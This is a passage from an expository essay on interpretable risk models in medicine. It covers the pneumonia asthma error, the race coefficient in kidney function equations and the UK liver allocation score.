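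They decided that the network was too risky for a planned clinical trial and chose logistic regression instead, the kind of formula used earlier for age and lactate. The logistic model had learned the same thing about asthma, but its error was a single negative coefficient, which they could change to zero or a positive number.

It is less clear how much this choice reduced accuracy. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, a wide gap. That dataset, described in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), had 2,287 patients, and the models predicted severe complications and certain emergencies as well as death.

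| Model | Training patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 1,601 | 0.863 |
| Rule learner | 1,601 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 1,601 | 0.774 |
| Logistic regression | 1,200 | 0.828 |
| Logistic regression | 800 | 0.829 |

Logistic regression did worse with more data, which suggests a problem in the largest run. Cooper and colleagues suspect that their method of choosing inputs caused it. The rule learner, with 35 readable rules, was not significantly worse than the network.

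On the larger dataset, Caruana and colleagues found that the network led logistic regression by only about 0.02. In the 1997 study of the same patients, Cooper and colleagues compared eight models by how many of the patients each predicted would survive had died. The error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. A future study would have needed about 450,000 patients, on average, to show that logistic regression differed from one of the other models. The network had about 600 weights, while the smallest model used nine inputs and ten parameters. These results fit well with Rudin's claim that simple models often match complex ones on structured data, and the researchers probably gave up little accuracy for a model they could check.

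The 2005 study also estimated how the network would have performed on 686 test patients. It would have sent 394 home, of whom 5 had a serious outcome. Doctors had sent 280 home, and 5 of those also had a serious outcome. Following the network's advice in emergency departments across the United States might have saved about $1.5 billion a year. But the estimate assumes that the 132 of the 394 patients whom hospitals had treated would have done just as well at home. The asthma rule is a reason to doubt this assumption, which Cooper and colleagues acknowledge needs testing.

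### The same pattern in an additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with an additive model that also allows for pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fⱼₖ is a coloured map for two inputs. The model had 46 curves and 10 maps. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The comparison did not include a neural network, but the 1990s network's reported lead of about 0.02 would put it roughly level with the additive model.

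The asthma graph again showed lower risk for patients with asthma. An expert can delete this graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The method sets each graph's average over the training patients to zero, so deleting one does not push everyone's predicted risk up or down.

The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may receive earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s researchers had not recognised either problem. In a talk abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the old network had probably learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease too, but nobody knew because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. Reading the rules was therefore an incomplete check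 on the network, which is consistent with Rudin's argument about post-hoc explanations.

Some of the oddities came from the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, a range that covers nearly all healthy adults. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded value in that range. The database stored both normal and missing heart rates as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. A hospital that entered real heart rates of 70 or 80 would have been using a part of the curve based on no data.

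#### What editing can and cannot repair

Spotting the asthma error was easier than correcting it. The records show how asthma patients fare with intensive treatment, so a doctor has to use other knowledge to decide how far the asthma graph should rise above zero. Deleting the graph may also leave part of the pattern, because related inputs such as wheezing and chronic lung disease have their own graphs. Caruana and colleagues caution that the graphs reflect correlations and would change if the model were retrained with different inputs. They do not report testing an edited version on new patients.

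Whether the asthma graph needs correcting depends on who uses the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original model is right for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually receive, and asthma patients do die less often. The same model needs correcting before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment.

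A second model in the 2015 paper shows how size limits this kind of inspection. It predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, and it was trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 inputs each. Its AUC of 0.783 was about the same as that of boosted trees. But it has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues examined only the six that added most to the risk for each of three patients. For one patient, with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the top four were counts of earlier hospital stays. Such a list is a useful summary of one prediction, but a term with the wrong sign could easily go unnoticed among thousands of others.

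#### Who was reading

The people who found these errors had built the models or worked closely with those who had. Michael Fine, a physician who specialised in pneumonia research, worked on the original project and helped with the 2015 study. They were looking for faults, and no patient was waiting for their decision. The asthma error was also easy to recognise once someone saw it, because a single input changed the prediction in the wrong direction. By contrast, a reader had to imagine a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms to foresee the apartment formula's failure.

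The researchers might have found the asthma error without being able to read the network. Most of the 46 inputs were yes-or-no facts. A developer could have switched each one from "no" to "yes" for every patient and rerun the network, and asthma would probably have stood out because the predicted risk fell. A few dozen such tests might have exposed the chest-pain pattern as well. Like the rules, these tests would have missed some dangerous combinations of inputs.

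### Testing doctors and data scientists

Controlled studies have since tested whether specialists can read a model they did not build. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested this with twelve clinicians, who reviewed eight graphs from an additive model as they might before a hospital adopted it. The clinicians judged whether statements about the graphs were true or false and were right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tended to feel certain that they had understood.

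These are good results for people who had no part in building the model. However, the doctors' understanding depended on how complex the graphs were, and the researchers identified several other problems with interpretation. The statements tested whether doctors could read a graph correctly, but a doctor who sees that the model predicts lower risk for patients with asthma still has to ask why and realise that the answer makes the model unsafe.

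#### Planted errors in an income model

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), data scientists often did not take that further step. The team included Caruana, so advocates of additive models were testing their own kind of tool. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted such problems in 1994 American census data and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

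In one case, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. Analysts often fill in missing values this way, and here the replacement created a sudden spike in predicted income at 38. As with the asthma pattern, the model had accurately learned something misleading from its data.

Eleven data scientists from a large technology company explored the data. Six used an additive model and its graphs, and five used boosted trees, a black box, with SHAP explanations. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 90.7% and 90.4%. Each participant answered questions designed to lead them to six problems, and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems.

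Only four of the eleven questioned the spike at 38. One participant with the additive model saw this error in the graph but accepted it as a fact about income, writing, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and widely used.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the real displays, and the others saw displays with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People shown the additive model read the displays more accurately and with less mental effort than people shown SHAP. When the names were rearranged, they were also more sceptical of the model than the SHAP group. The study therefore gives some support to readable models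 over post-hoc explanations.

But few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data or the model. Scrambling the names did not significantly change how ready people thought the model was for use, and about two thirds of all participants rated its readiness above neutral. Only 1.9% accurately described what the vertical axis on the graph for a single input meant, and nearly half did not understand it at all. These figures combine both tools. People with more experience of machine learning read the displays better and were less willing to deploy the model.

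The results help explain why the pneumonia case went well. A physician who sees a model in which asthma lowers the risk of death knows immediately that something is wrong, while a data scientist who sees one in which income peaks at 38 can easily invent a reason for it. Expertise in the subject may matter more than expertise in models for catching this kind of error, though no study described here compared the two directly.

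#### Simple models and black boxes in public policy

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested the assumption that simple models are easier to understand. Using models for two public-policy problems, people tried to anticipate a model's output and identify its most important input, and said how well they felt they understood it. Black boxes were about as understandable as interpretable models by these measures.

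Bell and colleagues suggest two reasons: interpretable models have their own weaknesses as explanations, and additional information about a model can confuse people and make them perform worse. The second reason is consistent with the apartment experiments, where people who saw eight coefficients did poorly. It does not contradict the pneumonia case, because a person can be bad at predicting a model's output and still notice that one coefficient has the wrong sign.

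### Readable rules in hospitals

Doctors have used readable risk rules on real patients, including one built from the same pneumonia records. In *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997), Fine and colleagues used the 14,199 patients to derive a rule that sorts people into five classes by their risk of death within 30 days. They checked it on 38,039 other inpatients and on the 2,287 patients in the smaller dataset, some of whom were treated at home. Including home patients made the rule less dependent on the assumption that they fare the same as hospital patients.

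Cooper and colleagues' 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which clinicians could see a mortality model's output. The hospitals used fewer resources, and patients did not fare worse. This is direct evidence that a risk model can improve decisions about admission. The trial did not test whether clinicians benefited from being able to read the model, because it did not include a black box with the same output for comparison.

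Fine did not expect doctors to follow the rule blindly. In *When should you admit*, a newsletter article for clinicians, he says, "We don't view this as a cookbook," and notes that doctors also consider factors the rule leaves out. The article reports that the rule worked well at Massachusetts General Hospital alongside nurses' home visits, extra criteria for admission and discharge, and an emphasis on doctors' judgment. These other measures make it hard to say how much the rule itself contributed.

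Physicians also readily used a short rule for patients with suspected heart problems. According to *Decision rule improves cardiac triage*, they applied it to 832 of 1,008 patients (83%) and evaluated it favourably. The form asked for the facts needed to apply the rule and left space to explain any departure from its recommendation. The researchers had also spent three months on pilot testing to win the physicians' support.

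Other readable rules have changed little, even though doctors could understand them. The Goldman chest pain protocol used eleven facts, nine from the clinical examination and two from an electrocardiogram. When Lee and colleagues tested it in practice, they found no significant change in admissions to hospital or to the coronary care unit, and no significant savings.

### Do explanations improve joint decisions?

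The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the system, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did better than people without AI, but they often lowered the performance of a system that would have been more accurate without them.

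Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explaining a system's outputs made no significant difference to how well people and the system performed together. Their relative skill mattered more. The combination tended to outperform both people alone and the system alone when people were the more accurate of the two, but tended to do worse than the system alone when the system was better.

This is a problem for the claim that people with a readable model will catch its errors. If a risk formula is more accurate than doctors on average, doctors who override it must be right about the exceptions often enough to outweigh the times they reject good advice. The asthma patients are such an exception, and a doctor who knows about them would be right to override the formula. But the 1990s researchers could correct the formula itself, which would fix the error for every patient, even if their doctor hadn't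 noticed it.

In the earlier paper *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that adding explanations to an AI system's predictions had no detectable effect on people's performance. People did perform better with an AI system that explained itself than they did alone, but that benefit seems to have come from the predictions.

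Neither result settles the question for equation-form models. Experiments on explanations often test post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP instead of readable models. An average over many tasks can also hide a benefit for experts who know what a coefficient should look like.

There is little direct evidence on whether specialists make better decisions with an equation than with an equally accurate neural network, because very few studies have made that comparison. Kaur and colleagues compared models of nearly equal accuracy, but their black box was a set of boosted trees with explanations, and they measured what people noticed in the displays. The apartment experiments did not use a network, and in DeStefano and colleagues' study of a fashion company, the two models gave different recommendations.

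## The kidney function equation and its race coefficient

The pneumonia researchers caught the asthma error before any hospital relied on their model, but American laboratories spent about 20 years reporting results from short published equations with a disputed race coefficient. The equations estimate kidney function from a blood test. They gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients of the same age and sex with the same test result.

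### The equation

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the rate at which the kidneys filter the blood, in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size. It is normally above 90 in adults under 60, and a rate below 15 marks the most severe stage of kidney disease. Measuring it directly takes an infusion and carefully timed samples, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published this equation:

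GFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

S is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre, and κ is a reference level, 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. The min and max terms take the smaller and the larger of two numbers, so the equation switches between two curves at κ. Above κ, doubling the creatinine cuts the estimate by 57%. Below κ, the exponent is α (−0.411 for men and −0.329 for women), and doubling the creatinine cuts a man's estimate by only 25%. Each year of age lowers the estimate by 0.7%.

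For a 54-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, S/κ is 4, and the estimate is

141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^54 ≈ 141 × 0.187 × 0.684 ≈ 18

If he is Black, the last factor raises this to 20.9. The older MDRD equation, named after a study called Modification of Diet in Renal Disease, has a larger race coefficient:

GFR = 175 × S^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 [if female] × 1.212 [if Black]

It gives the same man 17.8, or 21.5 if he is Black.

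Anyone with a pocket calculator can compute either equation, but the coefficients in the 2009 version are easy to misread. A woman's estimate is about 25% lower than a man's at any creatinine level of 0.9 or above, even though the equation multiplies women's estimates by 1.018, because κ also differs by sex. Even Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an influential critique of race adjustments in medicine, overlook κ when they call the race correction larger than the sex correction of 1.018.

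### The threshold of 20

In the United States, candidates for a kidney transplant start to gain waiting time when their GFR falls to 20 or below, or when they begin dialysis. Poff (2022) sets out this rule in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*, a briefing for the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules for sharing organs. The estimate determines only when waiting time begins, whereas the UK's liver allocation score ranks patients directly. But waiting time strongly affects who is offered a kidney.

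The 54-year-old man gains waiting time from the day he registers if his estimate is 18, but gains none if it is 20.9. Because of the 2009 coefficient, every Black candidate whose estimate would otherwise have been between 17.3 and 20 also gained none. A patient whose estimate falls by 2 a year takes about 16 months to cross that range. He may also reach a specialist later, because the higher estimate makes his kidneys look healthier.

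Whether the rule wronged him depends on his actual kidney function, which nobody can determine by reading the equation. If the coefficient is right for him, his true GFR is about 20.9, and he waits no longer than a white patient with the same kidney function. If it is wrong, he loses more than a year of priority.

### Where the coefficient came from

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the race coefficient to the first MDRD equation, which researchers developed in 1999 from 1,628 patients with kidney disease. In the data, Black participants had higher creatinine than white participants with the same measured GFR, age and sex. The researchers pointed to earlier studies that had found greater average muscle mass in Black people, which would produce more creatinine.

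Mohottige and colleagues object that those studies relied on convenience samples and unvalidated ways of measuring muscle, and that diet or other factors could explain the difference. Staff in the MDRD study assigned ethnicity by skin colour, and its analysis counted Hispanic and Asian participants as white.

The CKD-EPI researchers had more data, from 8,254 people in ten studies. At the same creatinine, age and sex, measured GFR averaged 15.9% higher in Black participants, which gave the factor of 1.159. But most of the roughly 2,600 Black participants came from a single study of people with high blood pressure. That study included no one with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease, and nearly half its participants had incomes below $15,000 a year. The coefficient substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of Europeans with African ancestry, and the equations also performed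 poorly in South Africa and Ghana. A coefficient that captured a biological trait shared by all Black people should have worked in these places too.

A doctor can infer little about one patient from an average difference of 15.9%. The equation has two racial categories, so someone with one Black and one white parent gets either the whole adjustment or none of it.

Doctors who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death knew something was wrong. But the race coefficient came with a plausible-sounding medical reason, and many specialists saw the MDRD equation as an advance for equity because its developers had included Black patients at all.

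### Two results on every report

The coefficient was standard from 1999 to 2021. Mohottige and colleagues put this period at "nearly four decades", which is inconsistent with the date they give for the first equation that included the coefficient.

According to Poff, large laboratories such as Labcorp and Quest Diagnostics printed two kidney function estimates on their reports, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Anyone who read a report could see that the estimate depended on race, and could calculate the coefficient by dividing one estimate by the other.

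Organised criticism of the race coefficient came late. In 2019, Nwamaka Eneanya and two colleagues published a medical journal article questioning the use of race in estimating kidney function. In August 2020, Vyas and colleagues listed race-adjusted tools from across medicine. They argued that while the cause of the creatinine difference remained uncertain, doctors should favour practices that might reduce health inequities. They also noted that clinicians had already persuaded some institutions to drop the adjustment. That September, four members of Congress asked a federal health agency to review race-based algorithms.

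The two main American kidney organisations set up a joint task force in July 2020. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, reports that the task force worked for ten months and recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a new equation without race. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) had produced this equation in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* by refitting the 2009 model to the same data without race. The new equation gives the 54-year-old man an estimate of about 19, whatever his race, so he would now gain waiting time. The OPTN banned race-based estimates for its purposes from 27 July 2022, but let hospitals choose any equation without race.

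### What removal costs

Defenders of the coefficient had warned that dropping it could lead doctors to diagnose and treat kidney disease in Black patients who did not have the disease. Inker and colleagues tested this concern on 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured directly. The table gives the median error of each creatinine equation, in the same units as GFR.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
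|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race coefficient | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, coefficient simply dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, fitted again without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

The first row supports the critics, since the old equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function. But hospitals that responded by deleting the coefficient used the version with the largest error for Black patients. The 2021 equation splits the error between the groups without narrowing the gap between them. The split depends on who was in the data used to fit the equation, and 31.5% of those people were Black.

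These errors can harm patients whether the estimate is too low or too high. A low estimate can bring earlier treatment and an earlier place on the transplant list, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug because it is unsafe for people with poor kidney function. A high estimate can lead a doctor to prescribe such a drug to a patient it could harm. The best equation for deciding who joins a waiting list may therefore not be the best for choosing a dose, much as the pneumonia model suited an insurer but not a doctor.

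*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a review, reports that a team led by Hsu also found larger errors when it left race out of creatinine equations, even after accounting for other influences on creatinine. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without the separate value for Black patients. It adds that the 2009 equation is more accurate for people who are not Black.

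Inker and colleagues' test provides little evidence about which equation is right for transplant candidates with a GFR near 20. Only 14 of its 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30, so the errors in the table mostly come from people with much healthier kidneys.

A second blood test, which measures the protein cystatin C, avoids much of the trade-off. The kidneys also filter this protein, and race adds little to estimates based on it. Inker and colleagues' equation that uses cystatin C and creatinine but not race had smaller errors in Black participants and a smaller gap between the groups. More than 90% of its estimates were within 30% of the measured value. Laboratories still need faster and cheaper ways to run the test before doctors can use it routinely.

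### Giving back the lost time

The ban helped new candidates but did not restore the waiting time that others had already lost. The OPTN's committees first proposed letting hospitals correct their waiting lists voluntarily, because they expected complaints about the work involved. Public comments overwhelmingly favoured making the corrections compulsory. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* reports that the board approved the order unanimously on 5 December 2022, and that it took effect on 5 January 2023. Under the committees' proposal, hospitals had a year to review every Black candidate on their lists.

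To restore time, a hospital needed an old laboratory result that fell below the threshold of 20 only when the race coefficient was left out. Poff gives the example of a candidate who qualifies because their estimate was 22 with the coefficient and 19 without it. A candidate with estimates of 14 and 11 does not qualify, because both were already below 20. Hospitals could submit a report that showed both values, or recalculate the estimate themselves with any equation that left out race.

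The order could restore more waiting time than candidates had lost because of the threshold alone. For candidates who qualify by GFR rather than dialysis, waiting time normally starts no earlier than the day they register, but the OPTN did not apply this limit to restored time. Someone whose estimate without the coefficient was 19 in 2020, and who registered in 2022, could gain those two years. This seems fair if the coefficient delayed the referral, but committee members pointed out that late referral affects patients of every race.

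Old records were often missing. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre. About 40% were credited with extra waiting time, 38% had no suitable laboratory report, and nine patients had died. The order also could not help patients who had never been put on a waiting list.

### More transplants, then a decline

Khazanchi and colleagues published a national evaluation in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that it covered 181,314 candidates, including 56,344 Black candidates. Hospitals restored a total of 51,061 years of waiting time to 21,119 people, with a median gain of 1.7 years. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0).

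The transplant rate for other candidates did not change significantly. This matters because donated kidneys are scarce, so moving some people up the list might have left fewer for others. The confidence interval still includes a decrease of up to 1.8 transplants per 1,000 listings for these other candidates. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes around the start of 2023 may have contributed to the increase.

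A second article, HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, discusses why the gains have stalled. It has no new data, only the same evaluation and an interview with Pranav Garimella, the chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund. After the initial rise, the transplant rate for Black candidates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) gives the study period as January 2023 to June 2025. Over that period, the monthly declines would total about 3 per 1,000, more than half of the initial gain.

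But the rate for all other candidates fell equally fast, so these figures do not show Black candidates losing ground relative to others. The cause of the decline probably affected everyone. Garimella describes the policy as repaying a historical debt, and a one-off repayment should eventually stop producing extra transplants as the people who received it leave the list. He sees getting onto the list as the remaining obstacle, for financial and social reasons that changing the equation will not remove.

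### A coefficient anyone could see

The published coefficient made the dispute much easier to conduct. Vyas and colleagues could state exactly how much the equation raised a Black patient's estimate, and doctors could work out which patients' estimates it kept above 20. Hospitals could then recalculate results from years earlier without asking anyone's permission. Glenn Rodríguez could not recalculate his COMPAS score, and if the kidney equation had been secret, every hospital would have depended on its owner to rerun the old cases.

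Yet doctors, laboratories and patients saw the coefficient or its effect for 20 years without forcing a change. The apartment experiments tested whether people notice an error within about a minute, but lack of time cannot explain a 20-year delay. Laboratory computers did the calculation, the medical explanation discouraged further questions, and the patients who lost waiting time had no power over the equation. Critics had to reject the explanation before organisations with authority over laboratories and waiting lists removed the coefficient.

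Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found racial bias in another medical algorithm, though they had no suspicious coefficient to start from. The algorithm is a commercial tool that selects patients for a programme of extra help from nurses and doctors. Such tools cover about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital with their health records. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk entered the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8.

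The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care without using race as an input, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Publishing the algorithm as an equation might not have exposed this bias, because a reader could have found every coefficient reasonable for predicting cost. The important fact was that the developers had chosen cost as a substitute for illness, which a reader could learn from a description of the model but not from its coefficients. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to the algorithm's inputs and objective as well as its scores, which let them explain the bias after the comparison with health records had revealed it.

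## The UK liver allocation score

The dispute over the Transplant Benefit Score, like the bias in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, stems from the choice of target. The score determines who gets the first offer of many donated livers in the UK. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced it on 20 March 2018. A statistician could write out the score's regression equations in full, but it tends to rank older patients above younger ones who are just as ill by other measures.

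### Two survival curves

Before 2018, each liver went to a regional transplant centre, which chose among its patients by need, usually measured by UKELD, a simple formula based on a few blood tests. The new scheme ranks patients across the country. For each liver, a computer predicts how long every suitable patient would live with that liver and without a transplant, and the patient predicted to gain the most time gets the first offer.

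One equation covers life on the waiting list and another covers life after a transplant. Both work like the Cox model described earlier, in which a weighted sum of inputs raises or lowers a patient's risk of death relative to a baseline. If S₀(t) is the probability that a baseline patient is still alive at time t, the probability for a patient with weighted sum r is

S(t) = S₀(t)^(e^r)

For example, if 60% of baseline patients survive a year and r is 0.7, then e^0.7 is about 2 and the patient's chance is 0.6², or 36%. The score is the area between the patient's two survival curves over five years:

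score = ∫₀⁵ (S_transplant(t) − S_waiting(t)) dt

The area under a survival curve up to year five is the number of those five years that the patient can expect to live. The score is therefore the time that the transplant should add within that period. Researchers usually give it in days, with a maximum of about 1,826.

Public explanations can be less precise than this definition. The British Liver Trust, a charity that helped consult patients about the scheme, describes the score as the difference between a person's chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. That measure doesn't distinguish a patient who would die next month without a transplant from one who would die in four years, since neither would be alive at year five. The area between the curves differs by almost four years for these two patients.

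NHS Blood and Transplant's policy *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation*, in force from October 2025, lists 22 inputs to the score. Sixteen describe the patient, including age, type of disease and several blood tests, and six describe the donor. Earlier accounts give 28 inputs. The policy defines the score as "utility", the patient's expected survival with the liver on offer, minus "need", their expected survival without a transplant. The sickest patients therefore have the lowest figure for need, which raises their score. The policy does not give the coefficients. A team led by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, built a web calculator for the score, so researchers evidently obtained enough detail to reproduce it.

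The score does not decide who receives every liver. The most urgent patients come first, and one in ten of the livers that reach the ordinary adult list goes to people with less common complications, in order of waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to local centres, where doctors choose the recipient.

### Nothing counts after year five

Suppose a 25-year-old can expect to live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant. Even a transplant certain to succeed could add only 1.5 years to her score, however many decades it added to her life. The invented figures below compare her with a 65-year-old who would die much sooner without a transplant.

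| Years | Aged 25 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expected in the next five years, no transplant | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Life expected in the next five years, with transplant | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| **Score** | **1.0** | **3.4** |
| Whole remaining life, no transplant | 6 | 1 |
| Whole remaining life, with transplant | 40 | 13 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **34** | **12** |

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available, and that this limit undermines the scheme's purpose. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's expected survival with a new liver is about 4.5 of the five years. The score subtracts expected survival without a transplant from this nearly constant figure, so in practice it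 mostly measures need, although it was supposed to balance need against benefit.

Checking the coefficients one by one would not reveal this problem. A coefficient that makes the risk of death on the waiting list rise with age looks medically reasonable, and may well be correct. But the subtraction turns that higher risk into a higher score, and the five-year limit excludes the later years of survival that would have counted in a young patient's favour.

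But a reader could work this out from the target alone. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned through official channels that a five-year cap would understate the benefit to younger people. "Younger patients have not yet had the chance to live their lives," it wrote. Narayanan and colleagues note that public communications about the score emphasize its inputs, although the target often matters more for fairness.

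### Fewer deaths, older recipients

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), the scheme's developers, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describe how they built the two equations from national records. They then simulated three ways of allocating livers to a separate group of patients. One used only survival on the waiting list, another only survival after transplant, and the third the difference between them. They judged the difference best after comparing deaths on the list and years of life.

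In the scheme's first two years, mortality on the real waiting list fell significantly (p < 0.0001), and patients survived longer from the day they joined it (p = 0.005). Survival after transplant did not get worse. The score may not explain all of these benefits, because the UK moved from regional to national allocation at the same time, which by itself would have helped very ill patients in regions with few livers.

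Later results are more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports the share of patients who, within a year of joining the list, died or left it because their condition had worsened. This share was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since, so at least one group did slightly worse than patients under the old system. The pandemic disrupted transplants for part of this period, however.

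A modelling study from 2024 examined the effect of age. The researchers took the ages and blood results of 1,808 people whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed, added synthetic data for other inputs, and calculated their scores. The medians were:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
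| Predicted survival with transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

The two groups were equally ill by the earlier measure, but the older group's median score was nearly twice as high. Their predicted survival after a transplant differed by only 26 days, so almost all of the gap in scores came from the waiting-list equation. That fits Narayanan and colleagues' argument that the score mostly measures need. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates highly urgent disease, to reach the same score.

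The study calculated scores and did not follow individual livers. However, it states that after the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients and mortality evened out across age groups. A supporter of the scheme could reasonably count the more even mortality as a success.

The accuracy of the predictions of 861 and 263 days is also uncertain. The study warns of possible bias in the waiting-list data. One likely source is that patients leave the list when they receive a transplant, so nobody observes how long they would have lived without it. The pneumonia researchers had a similar problem with asthma patients, whose records showed only how they fared with intensive care.

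Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days for a liver, about 40 days longer than those over 60, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days.

### When cancer improved predicted survival

In the score's first three years, patients with liver cancer rarely received a liver through it. They were 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or deteriorated.

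In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found the cause by simulating patients with chronic liver disease and then adding cancer to their records. Adding cancer made patients less likely to be offered a liver, because it increased the score's estimate of how long they would survive without a transplant. By their measure, a small tumour multiplied predicted survival by about 2.1 and a large one by about 1.5.

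This problem resembles the asthma error, but no single coefficient contained it. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the scheme uses separate sets of equations for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different groups of people. The cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways.

Suppose the equation for patients without cancer gives a man a 50% chance of surviving a year on the list. With the same blood results, the cancer equation might give him 75% if he has a small tumour and 65% if he has a large one. A doctor who read the cancer equation would see that larger tumours reduce survival, as expected. Neither equation has a coefficient for cancer itself, since everyone in one group has it and nobody in the other does. The error, a higher predicted survival with cancer than without it, therefore appears only when someone calculates the same man's chances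 with both equations.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the equations in October 2022, which Narayanan and colleagues attribute to the cancer problem. In May 2023 it also set the coefficient for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the non-cancer equations, although the effect was statistically significant. Such edits are easy in an equation, as they were in the pneumonia model, but changing one coefficient could not make the score include the years after year five.

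### Sarah Meredith's score

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had been waiting for a liver since July 2021. Narayanan and colleagues write that she learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it and could not override it or appeal. When she asked the health service how it worked, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

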